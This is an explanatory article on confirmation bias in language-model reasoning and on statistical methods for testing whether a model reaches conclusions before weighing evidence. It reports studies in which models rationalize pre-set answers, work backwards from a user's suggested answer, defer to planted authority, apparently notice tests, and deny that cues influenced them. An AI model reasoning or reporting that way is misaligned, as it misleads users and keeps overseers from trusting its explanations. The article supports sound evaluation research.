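# Confirmation bias and cherry-picked evidence in language-model reasoning, and how to test for a conclusion reached before the evidence

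## What it means for a model to decide before it looks at the evidence

Confirmation bias is a systematic tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour a view one already holds. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than sixty years. Researchers have recently begun to look for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI research assistants.

Someone asks a model whether a city's congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre, has worked. The model writes that traffic fell, buses ran faster and the air got cleaner, and concludes that the charge works. It could have produced this same text in two ways. It may have gone through what it had on the subject and based its verdict on these three points, or it may have leaned towards "works" as soon as it had processed the question and then produced three points that fit.

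The order of sentences in a model's answer does not show whether the model reached its conclusion before considering the evidence, because of how it produces text. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each one, the network processes all the text so far (the question, any documents and its own earlier words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes billions of computations for every word and acknowledges that Anthropic does not understand how models do most of what they do. By the time the first word of an answer appears, the network has already processed the whole question and may well have computed something close to the verdict.

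Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Writing these steps can help a model reach its answer, since each step becomes input for the next. But a model can also build the steps to suit an answer it already has. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model. When a user suggested an answer to a difficult problem, the model worked backwards from that answer to build a chain of reasoning that led to it.

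### Timing and direction

People who complain that a model "decided first" may have either of two claims in mind, and the two need different tests.

One claim, about timing, is only that the model had an early stance and that its final answer agreed with it. A model's stance is the answer or side it favours at a given moment, and how strongly, if researchers can measure that. Its early stance is the one it has before it reasons in writing or before it sees the evidence at issue. These can be quite different moments, so an experimenter has to state which one a test is about.

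The other claim is about direction: having an early stance, the model then sought, read or weighed the evidence to fit.

There is decent evidence that models often take a stance early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after every sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, or commitment point, the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average. The 32% figure combines quite different tasks, including one where the model only had to choose a software tool and almost never changed its choice. On multiple-choice questions, about half the answers never changed.

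Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads information such as the coming answer from the model's internal activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could read some decisions about using a tool before the model had written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On most kinds, the probe predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On logical deduction, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on that task, so the models seem to have relied on it more to reach their answers there.

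A model can decide before it looks at the evidence without treating any evidence unfairly. If it knows the answer to a simple question and then explains it, the explanation is a post-hoc rationalization, a written justification for an answer that was already settled. Cox and colleagues point out that this habit can be efficient. If a model is confident and usually right, deriving the answer again wastes computation, and if it makes a mistake partway through a chain of thought, it may do better to return to its first answer than to continue from the mistake. But if the first answer is wrong, the model may invent premises or draw a conclusion that does not follow from them.

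To tell whether an early stance directs the reasoning, one has to look at how it affects the model's handling of the material. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) split the process into two stages, writing the reasoning and then using it to answer. They estimated the early stance from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers when it had to reply without reasoning first. The stance was related both to what the model wrote and to how far the written reasoning affected the answer. This is closer to what people mean by bias, but the analysis is correlational, and how well a model knows a subject could plausibly influence both its early stance and its reasoning.

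A model can also form an early stance after reading some of the evidence. It may read one document with no leaning, form a stance from it, and misread the next document to match. This is one way the order of the documents can change the answer.

Some papers use "confirmation bias" for a different problem, in which the user supplies the stance. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, compare questions such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful to humans in small doses?" with versions that ask what evidence challenges the view. The wording changes how accurate the answers are. They grant that this does no harm if the user wants only one side. A model that gives a one-sided answer to a one-sided question is arguably just following instructions, so such questions are a poor test of how it would treat evidence when someone wants a balanced verdict.

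### Where bias can enter

A stance can affect how a model searches for evidence, how it interprets that evidence, and how it weighs it, which includes deciding when to stop.

Suppose the model in the congestion-charge case can search the web. It searches for "congestion charge benefits" and never checks whether the traffic moved to neighbouring streets. Without a search tool, the model can be selective in the same way about what it recalls from its training. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) suggests a similar pattern in human memory, where people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures.

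Biased interpretation is harder to catch than omission because the model does report the evidence. For example, it writes that it is too early to tell when a six-month study finds no change in traffic, but that the effect is clear when another six-month study finds a fall. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the research on people, describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a school test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a well-off home judged the performance to be above grade level, while those who believed the child came from a poor one judged it to be below.

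Finally, a model can find the contrary study, describe it correctly and still give it too little weight. It can also stop searching as soon as the evidence seems to favor the conclusion it started with. Kunda discusses a theory by the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues in which people with different goals reason in much the same way but stop at different points. A finished answer gives little sign that the model stopped early, because the reader does not know how much further it would have looked if the first few results had gone the other way.

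Any of these can lead to cherry-picking, which means presenting or using a selection of evidence that favours one side more than the available evidence does. Cherry-picking can also be deliberate. Nickerson contrasts the unwitting selectivity that psychologists usually mean by confirmation bias with the work of attorneys and debaters, whose job is to build a case for one side. A model told to argue for the congestion charge is in the attorney's position, so a lopsided answer from it is not evidence of bias.

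### The ideas from psychology

The classic experiment is a number puzzle from *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. After each set, he told them whether it conformed. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two, and tried sets that fit it, such as 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18. Numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order, so every such set conformed, and these tests could not show the students that their guess was wrong.

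Six of Wason's 29 participants gave the right rule at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets of numbers on average, often including sets that contradicted the ideas they had stated. The 22 who first announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four on average. Wason described "the selection of facts to justify prejudices" as the crudest form of such inference. Other researchers have since given the task to language models.

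Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from this result. On their account, the students used a positive test strategy, testing cases in which they expected the property to appear. The strategy fails in the number puzzle because every sequence that fits the guess also fits the true rule. If the guess is too broad, only positive tests can expose the error.

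Positive tests, which check cases the hypothesis flags, are also the better choice when the target is rare and the hypothesis flags about the right number of cases. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people have a disease, and a hypothesis flags 100 people, 60 of them correctly. The other 40 flagged people are healthy, so checking a flagged person has a 40% chance of finding a mistake. The hypothesis also misses 40 sick people, but they are among the 900 it did not flag. Checking one of those 900 has about a 4% chance of finding a mistake, so the positive test is nine times as likely to prove the hypothesis wrong.

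Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish two things that people call "seeking disconfirmation": testing cases that one expects to lack the property, and testing the cases most likely to show that one is mistaken. The second is the one that matters. So when a model searches for cities where congestion charges succeeded, the wording of the search alone does not show that the model decided before it looked at the evidence. We would also need to know whether the search could have returned cities where the charges failed, and what the model did with any it found.

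Kunda argued that people are sometimes motivated to be accurate and sometimes to reach a particular conclusion. In the second case, they tend to pick the beliefs and rules most likely to lead to the conclusion they want. But they can reach it only if they can assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and so they keep up what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity". In one experiment, mostly extraverted students who were led to think that introversion helps academic success rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as extraverts.

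Kunda describes a serious objection to this line of research. Critics in the 1970s argued that people might draw flattering conclusions because their prior beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible, even without wishing them true. The objection is, if anything, stronger for language models, because it is far from clear what it would mean for a model to want a conclusion. Machine-learning papers mostly avoid the problem by using "motivated reasoning" loosely, for reasoning that something other than the evidence steers towards a particular conclusion. Some apply the term to any shift towards a hint that the model does not acknowledge. Anthropic's researchers used it for Claude 3.5 Haiku's working backwards from a user's answer.

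Nickerson distinguishes motivated from unmotivated confirmation bias. People treat evidence selectively when they have a belief to defend, but they also do it when they have no stake in the hypothesis. In experiments with beads drawn from a bag, drawing a given colour could make people more confident in a hypothesis about the contents even when that colour was equally likely whether the hypothesis was true or false. They had nothing obvious to gain from this. Because this bias doesn't require a motive, one can look for the same pattern in a model without first deciding what, if anything, the model wants.

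Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) gives the best-known illustration of a conclusion that comes before its arguments. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and imperfect signs point to one box or the other. A "clever arguer", hired by the owner of box B, writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first and writes an estimate underneath. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's conclusion but not the arguer's, which depended on which owner paid more and was written before any signs were listed.

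In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would count as evidence that an author had written the conclusion first. Researchers now ask roughly the same question about language models. Another commenter observed that people often start with only a tentative conclusion. Someone might start with an estimate of 65 and move only to 55, when an unbiased reading of the evidence would give 45. A biased model would probably resemble this person more than the clever arguer, and this kind of bias is harder to detect.

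### Why an early opinion is no fault in itself

Whether someone has moved far enough is a question for Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change one's confidence in the hypothesis.

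Suppose a reasoner has read a good deal about other cities and puts the odds that a city's congestion charge works at 4 to 1, or 80%. A new study then reports a result that is four times as likely if the charge does not work as if it does. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, and 4 × 1/4 = 1, so a sound reasoner ends at even odds. Its earlier opinion affected its conclusion, as it should have. Someone who began at even odds would end at 1 to 4, or 20%, and the two would disagree after reading the same study without either of them being biased.

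A second reasoner also starts at 4 to 1 but counts the study as only 2 to 1 against the charge. It ends at 4 × 1/2 = 2 to 1, or 67%. The bias is in the update, since both reasoners started from the same odds. The same error can make the second reasoner more confident even when the evidence is balanced. If another study, just as strong, favours the charge, the two studies should cancel out and leave the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. But the second reasoner counts the favourable study in full and the other at half strength, so it ends at 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 to 1, or 89%.

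The same arithmetic shows why the clever arguer's list is weak evidence. If a writer picks three favourable studies from a large literature, and could have found three whether or not the charge works, the likelihood ratio for "this writer has shown me three favourable studies" is close to 1. Nickerson reports that people often consider only how well the evidence fits the hypothesis, and not how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. A reader who does this will mistake the list for strong support.

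In practice nobody hands out likelihood ratios. A model that discounts a study may have noticed that the data were poor, and then the smaller update is the right one. The final answer is not much help either, as a third reasoner shows:

| Reasoner | Odds before the study | How it counts the study | Odds after | Probability that the charge works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 against | 1 to 1 | 50% |
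| Biased | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 against | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Sound, with a stronger prior opinion | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 against | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The last two reach the same conclusion and could defend it with the same paragraph. To tell them apart, you need to know whether each had reached that conclusion before looking at the evidence.

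## Separating bias from chance variation and other explanations

Most tests of whether a model reached its conclusion before weighing the evidence use a paired comparison. A researcher runs each item under two conditions that differ in one respect and compares the results. In the congestion-charge case, the first prompt might contain the question and ten studies, and the second might add the sentence "I suspect the charge has failed." If the verdict changes from "works" to "failed", the added sentence may have biased the model, but the model might also have changed its answer without it, changed its answer after any added sentence, or had a good reason to change it.

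### How much answers vary on their own

Chance is the easiest of these to check. The researcher sends the unchanged prompt again and counts how many answers differ. Most of this run-to-run variation arises because the software picks tokens partly at random. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software in effect raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives A 70% and B 30% at temperature 1, it gives them about 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer is A every time.

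Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, whatever the prompt contains. A researcher runs it once without a suggestion and once with the suggestion that B is right. The chance that the first answer is A and the second is B is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so in about one test in five, a suggestion that has no effect will seem to have changed the answer. A single pair of transcripts in which the answer changes to match a user's suggestion is therefore weak evidence of bias until someone runs both prompts many times.

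Setting the temperature to zero hides the variation without removing the uncertainty. The model above would answer A every time, so the results would not show that B had a 30% share. A suggestion that raised B from 30% to 45% would leave the answer unchanged, while a much smaller shift, from 49% to 51%, would change it from A to B. When the model writes a chain of thought first, temperature zero shows only one of the many reasoning paths it could have taken.

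Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and shows that doing so can also shift the average score. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, its average score is 2/3. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly on questions where that chance was above 1/2 and always incorrectly on the rest. Three quarters of the range lies above 1/2, so the average score rises to 3/4 with no change to the model itself.

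Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee the same text twice. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding can change a sum slightly, and here the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 completions matched. These differences are small, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models a rounding difference in the early tokens can grow into a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.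 *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models do not accept temperature zero.

So it is usually better to leave the temperature where users will have it and measure the variation.

### Counting which way the answers move

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 two-option questions three times: once as a baseline, once with nothing changed, and once with an added sentence suggesting option B.

| Compared with the baseline | Changed towards B | Changed away from B | All changes | McNemar's statistic |
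|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 13 | 11 | 24 | 0.17 |
| B suggested | 31 | 9 | 40 | 12.1 |

McNemar's test is the standard way to analyse such pairs. If *b* answers change towards B and *c* change away from it, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

The formula gives (13 − 11)² / 24 = 0.17 for the rerun and (31 − 9)² / 40 = 12.1 for the suggestion. It leaves out the 160 questions whose answers did not change in the second comparison because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) puts it, they carry no information about a difference between the two conditions.

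The formula works because, if the suggestion does nothing, the two runs are interchangeable and each change is equally likely to go either way. This holds even for a model that strongly prefers A. For the 70–30 model, A then B has probability 0.7 × 0.3 and B then A has probability 0.3 × 0.7, so the two orders are equally likely. The changes therefore behave like fair coin tosses, where the squared difference between the numbers of heads and tails equals the number of tosses on average. So chance alone gives a statistic of about 1 on average, and one above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The suggestion's statistic of 12.1 is far above 3.84.

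Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes false positives a little less likely and gives 0.04 and 11.0 here. When there are few changes, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 11 would occur by chance 84% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 31 to 9 about 0.07% of the time.

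The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. B gained 22 answers under the suggestion and 2 on the rerun, whereas the totals alone, 40 changes against 24, could suggest an effect of 16 questions. If the 40 changes had split evenly between moves towards B and moves away from it, the statistic would be zero, because the extra sentence would have made the model's answers less stable without shifting them towards B overall. If the suggestion had produced only 24 changes, as many as the rerun, but 22 of them had been towards B, the statistic would be 16.7.

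Experiments can easily lose this information by accident. Many keep only the questions on which the model first gave a particular answer, often the correct one, and report how many of those answers "flip". On those questions, chance can only move answers away from the first one. In the invented example, a researcher who kept only the questions that began at A would find 13 changes towards B on a plain rerun and none away from it. This design can still work if the flip rate is compared with that of a control group that chance affects in the same way.

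The test can also miss effects when a suggestion backfires. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, gave five families of models forced choices, such as which of two groups to save from death. They ran each choice with no cue, with a cue towards one option and with a matching cue towards the other. The cues moved the share of choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 to 2.5 points when they reran the baseline. In one extreme case, a sentence about what a helpful AI assistant would favour moved the share choosing one group from 47% to 2% or 95%, depending on which group it named. But on the life-and-death choices, about 18% of the statistically significant effects ran opposite to the cue. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so the results are worth breaking down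 by model and by type of cue.

### Repeats, questions and multiple tests

One answer per question is a coarse measurement. If the researcher runs each prompt ten times, they can see, for example, that B rose from three answers to six on one question, and can average such differences over all the questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently. Data noise comes from having picked these questions and not others. Repeats reduce only the first. Miller gives a formula for the variance of an average score over *n* questions, each with *K* runs:

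variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*

If the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, running each one twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running each four times cuts it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a handful of repeats, new questions are usually a better use of money.

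Pairing, or using the same questions under both conditions, also helps because a question's difficulty affects both scores and cancels when they are subtracted. As an illustration, Wang compares two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The models would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold without pairing, but only by 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeats. The same arithmetic applies to one model under two prompts.

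A common mistake is to treat 200 questions with ten runs each as 2,000 independent answers. If the model gives the same answer to a question in all ten runs, the last nine add no information about how it treats other questions. One remedy is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and takes all the runs of each chosen question under both conditions. Repeating this at least a thousand times and recalculating the effect each time shows how much the effect depends on which questions were in the set. If several questions share a document or topic, the researcher should draw whole documents or topics instead of single questions. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when it accounted for this grouping as when it treated the questions as independent.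 Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also warn in *Position* that the textbook formulas for error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Researchers also tend to test many models, topics and wordings at once. Twenty tests of effects that do not exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.25% for each of twenty tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Blandfort and colleagues checked whether a model that had no detectable preference without a cue was easier to push one way than the other. On BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, 39% of these cases showed a significant imbalance before the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and 29% after it.

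### Placebo text

Rerunning the same prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance. But adding a suggestion also makes the prompt longer and puts new words next to the question, and these changes alone can affect the answers.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. When they changed only the patient's gender, the model changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions, compared with 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate by itself does not show gender bias.

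They also reanalysed an earlier study of medical triage with two Llama models. In 14 of 24 combinations of model, question and edit, the effect was larger than the variation between runs, but in 12 of those 14 it disappeared when the edits were compared with paraphrases. A plain rerun is therefore too weak a control for most purposes. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found the same in tests of tool use, where harmless rewording changed one small model's scores about 58 times as much as rerunning the prompt did.

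The placebo should change about as much text as the real edit. In the triage study, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers to one question, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. Comparing a one-word edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the edit's effect, and comparing a long edit with a light paraphrase would overstate it.

When a test adds a suggestion, the natural placebo is a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. For example, "I suspect the charge has failed" could be paired with "I read about the charge yesterday". *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which tested how sales phrases in product descriptions sway AI shoppers, compared a sales phrase with a neutral sentence of matched length. It also compared that neutral sentence with a second neutral one, where neither should have had an advantage. Even a neutral sentence can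 favour an answer, so it needs its own check. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) ran statistics questions 30 times with its added text and 30 times without it on 26 models, and confirmed that the differences in correct answers centred on zero. Other kinds of test need other placebos, such as a baseline with no arguments in legal cases or harmless edits to a dataset.

Yang and colleagues checked whether such a demanding control would hide real effects by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The answers changed in 87% of cases on the smaller model and 96% on the larger, and the test easily detected the difference. They concede that a paraphrase sometimes alters the meaning slightly, which sets the threshold for detecting an effect too high. A null result therefore means that the effect was no bigger than that of rewording, and a small bias could still exist.

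### Missing and refused answers

A model sometimes declines to choose, or writes something the software cannot read as A or B. If this happens equally often under both conditions, it only shrinks the sample. If it happens more often under one condition, it can make the model appear biased when it is not.

Suppose a model answers A on 100 questions and B on another 100. When the prompt suggests B, the model refuses 20 of the questions on which it would have answered A and leaves its other answers unchanged. B's share of the answers rises from 50% to 56% (100 of 180), even though the model didn't switch any answer from A to B. The researcher should therefore report refusals as a third outcome, and can also calculate B's share twice, counting every refusal first as A and then as B. This gives a range of 50% to 60%, which includes the original 50% and so the possibility of no effect.

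Missing answers are a practical problem on political topics. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four experiments on political opinion. They dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing under any condition, and only three models answered often enough in all four experiments. In one experiment, how often three of the models failed to answer depended on the instruction meant to affect their reasoning.

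### Rival explanations

Even if the shift is larger than chance or the placebo would produce, has a clear direction and does not come from refusals, it could have several explanations besides a bias towards the conclusion.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Changes in both directions, about as many as on a rerun | Repeat the unchanged prompt |
| Sensitivity to any edit | Similar changes after irrelevant text | Placebo of matched length |
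| A justified prior opinion | The model resists weak evidence but moves by the right amount when evidence is strong | Measure the early stance, state how reliable the evidence is, and compare the movement with Bayes' rule |
| Liking for a position | The model favours the first option, or the letter A, whatever it stands for | Run every item in both orders |
| Deference to the user | The shift depends on the user holding the view | Credit the same claim to the user, to someone else and to nobody |
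| Echo of words in the prompt | The shift follows the repeated word even in a sentence that denies the claim | Repeat the word in a denial, or paraphrase the claim without the word |
| A real preference for a conclusion | The shift follows the conclusion across wordings, orders and speakers | Keep the quality of the evidence fixed and reverse the side it supports |

Position bias can outweigh every other influence on a small model's choices. *A Cue's Hidden Price* left Llama-3.1-8B out of its claims about models in general because a product's place in the list was driving that model's choices. Running both orders cancels this bias in the average, but the results for each order are worth reporting separately, because a model that always picks the first option will look perfectly balanced once they are combined.

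The justified prior is harder to rule out as an explanation. One way is to choose at random which answer to suggest on each question. The model's prior opinions are then the same, on average, whether the suggestion is A or B, so they cannot explain a difference between the two groups of questions. This method works for testing the effect of suggestions, but not for testing whether the model is biased toward its own prior opinion.

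A deferring model takes its conclusion from someone else, but this often looks like confirmation bias because the model seems to argue for a conclusion it had from the start. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) separated deference to the user from deference to a source by attaching the same wrong answer to different speakers. In one version, the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the answer. In the other, the prompt attributed the answer to "the verified source". The source version overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers to trivia questions in seven of eight models, and in most models it had more effect than the user version. A placebo note in the same format changed at most 2.9% of the answers.

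They then looked for the two kinds of deference in the models' internal activity. In Qwen3.5, removing the pattern of activation linked to sources cut agreement with the wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by only 17. Removing the pattern linked to users cut agreement with the wrong source by 11 points and agreement with the wrong user by 42. A model that has learned not to flatter its user may therefore still defer to a confident document. Such deference can be rational, since a verified source is normally good evidence. The experiment measured how much weight the models gave to the label, but judging whether that was too much would require knowing how reliable such sources usually are.

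A word in the prompt can make the model more likely to write that word, so a model that answers "failed" after reading "I suspect the charge has failed" may be echoing the prompt rather than deferring to the user. "I doubt that the charge has failed" repeats the word while supporting the opposite view, so an echo should make "failed" more likely and deference should make it less likely. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether models share human illusions about time, separated the effect of the telltale words from that of rewriting by comparing passages without those words with paraphrases that kept them. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) used text with no repeated cues for the model to copy. It found that an authoritative header still shifted the choices of Gemma 4, an open Google model, when the competing documents had identical wording. When the wording differed,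 the effect was about half as large and could not be distinguished from zero.

A real preference for a conclusion is the hardest explanation to establish, because the others must be ruled out first. A model's treatment of its own maker is a promising place to look for one. According to *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), some AI systems downplay their creators' controversies more than other companies', though the effect was not statistically significant for Google or Alibaba. The order of the options or a user's hint could not produce such a preference, but training data about the company could. The preference would then be closer to a prior opinion, justified or not.

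### When the source of an argument affects its grade

Evidence usually comes from a named source, which can make bias harder to identify. If the studies in favour of a congestion charge come from a transport institute and the studies against it come from a motorists' club, a model that discounts the studies against it may be judging their source rather than defending an early stance.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes an experiment that separates some of these possibilities. Models rated the strength of identical arguments attributed to different sources, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a separate request for each rating. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about AI policy based on national security an average of 0.36 when the prompt attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it attributed it to College Republicans. For an argument based on civil rights, the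 averages were 0.74 and 0.72, respectively.

A general penalty for CODEPINK should have lowered both of the group's scores by a similar amount, and a weaker national-security text should have scored lower under both names. Even together, these effects cannot produce a gap of 0.28 on one text and almost none on the other, so the effect depends on the combination of author and content. Loi's preferred explanation is that the model gives an argument a lower score when it is unexpected from that author. The written assessments support this in some cases, though Loi does not treat them as proof of how the model arrived at a score. The experiment collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluator. GPT-4o and the evaluator showed only small interactions between author and content on every pair Loi tested with them.

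Loi does not think models should ignore sources, because who makes a claim matters when nobody can check it directly, and an admission against the speaker's own interest can be especially credible. In an earlier exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument appeared under the name of Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal strictness. In another conversation, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument appeared under the name of a Social Democrat who would not be expected to make it. Loi objects that the model gave no rule for when an unexpected speaker should raise an argument's score and when one should lower it, and that doubts about the attribution lowered the score for the argument's quality.

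The simplest precaution in a test of confirmation bias is to remove the source names, or to attribute favourable and unfavourable evidence to each source equally often. A researcher who also wants to study sources can pair every name with every text, as Loi did.

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. In the January 2026 abstract of his paper, Loi reported that source effects collapsed when models detected systematic testing, but he dropped that claim from the October revision. In eight of the audit's 26 conversations, the model gave the same rating every time, but Loi now says that the logs are not enough to explain why. Most of the audit presented the same argument under different names within a single conversation, which would make the purpose easy to guess. But some conversations with this format produced large differences.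 In two of the conversations where the ratings did not change, the model remarked that an argument should stand on its merits whoever makes it. This is consistent with the model having noticed the comparison, but it does not establish that noticing it kept the ratings level.

Blandfort and colleagues have more direct evidence that models can spot a cue. After a model had made its choice, they asked it whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it. In trials where a cue had significantly backfired, moving choices in the opposite direction, the models correctly identified the cue 78% of the time and denied that it had affected them. DeepSeek's model, however, usually admitted that the cue had pushed it the other way. The models may have noticed the cue only when asked, because the question told them to look for an influence, so these answers don't establish that they saw through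 the manipulation and overcorrected.

Some precautions take little effort. Running each condition in a separate conversation keeps the model from comparing them. Kumar and Chopra asked for free-form answers partly because multiple-choice questions may measure whether a model recognises a benchmark. Researchers can also search the chains of thought for remarks about being tested and analyse those runs separately. But a transcript without such remarks doesn't rule out that the model suspected a test, because it may not mention its suspicion.

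### Whether a model can be "motivated"

Motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense requires a goal, either to be accurate or to reach a particular conclusion. Pate and colleagues repeated experiments that had tried to switch these goals on and off in 8,558 people. In one, participants read about an American energy law. Some learned they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which was meant to make them loyal to their party. Others learned they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to make them careful. The first group moved towards their party's position, while the second did not differ from people given neither instruction.

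Pate and colleagues gave the same materials to the ten models without assigning them a personality, and compared each model's pattern of average answers across conditions with the human pattern. A score of 1 would mean that a model ranked the conditions exactly as people did, and 0 would mean no relation. The highest score was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy study, and most were below 0.35. No model consistently came close to the human pattern.

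Earlier studies found something closer to human motivated reasoning when they told models to play a person with particular politics. Pate and colleagues also tried demographic personas, on one of the four experiments and with some of the models, and did not find the human pattern. It is therefore unclear how much a persona contributes. It is also unclear what a persona effect would prove, because a model playing a loyal Republican may be predicting what such a person would write, with no stake of its own in the conclusion.

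The negative result has limits too. A model without a persona has no party, so a reminder of party loyalty gives it no position to defend. Many answers were missing, and several of the models were small or old. A model could also reason towards a favoured conclusion in a way that people do not, and a comparison with human averages would miss this. The study is good evidence against using these models in place of human survey respondents, but much weaker evidence about whether a model defends its own first answer.

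There is still a reasonable case for calling a model's reasoning "motivated". Psychologists cannot observe motives directly either, so they infer them when people treat the same evidence differently depending on which conclusion it supports. A model can show that pattern. Training also rewards some answers over others, which could make a model persistently favour certain conclusions, whether or not it feels anything. Loi similarly uses words like "belief" to describe how a system responds, leaving open whether it has a mind.

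Calling a model's reasoning "motivated" suggests an explanation before anyone has tested it. In a human experiment, the researcher can change what people want to be true while giving them the same evidence. With a model, the researcher usually supplies a motive by adding a sentence to the prompt, but that sentence also adds words to echo, a user to please and sometimes real information. Calling the resulting shift "motivated" can hide these other possible causes. A shift towards a user's hint is better described as a shift towards the hint. The term "motivated" is most defensible when the model still favours a conclusion after the hint, the speaker and the wording have changed.

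## Recording the model's answer before it reasons or sees evidence

To test whether a model defends its first answer, researchers need to know what that answer was, and the finished response usually doesn't show it. They commonly get it from the model's behaviour in four ways: asking for an immediate answer, reading the probabilities of the possible answers, asking for a first hypothesis, or cutting the written reasoning short and asking for an answer at that point. They can also use a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations before the model gives it.

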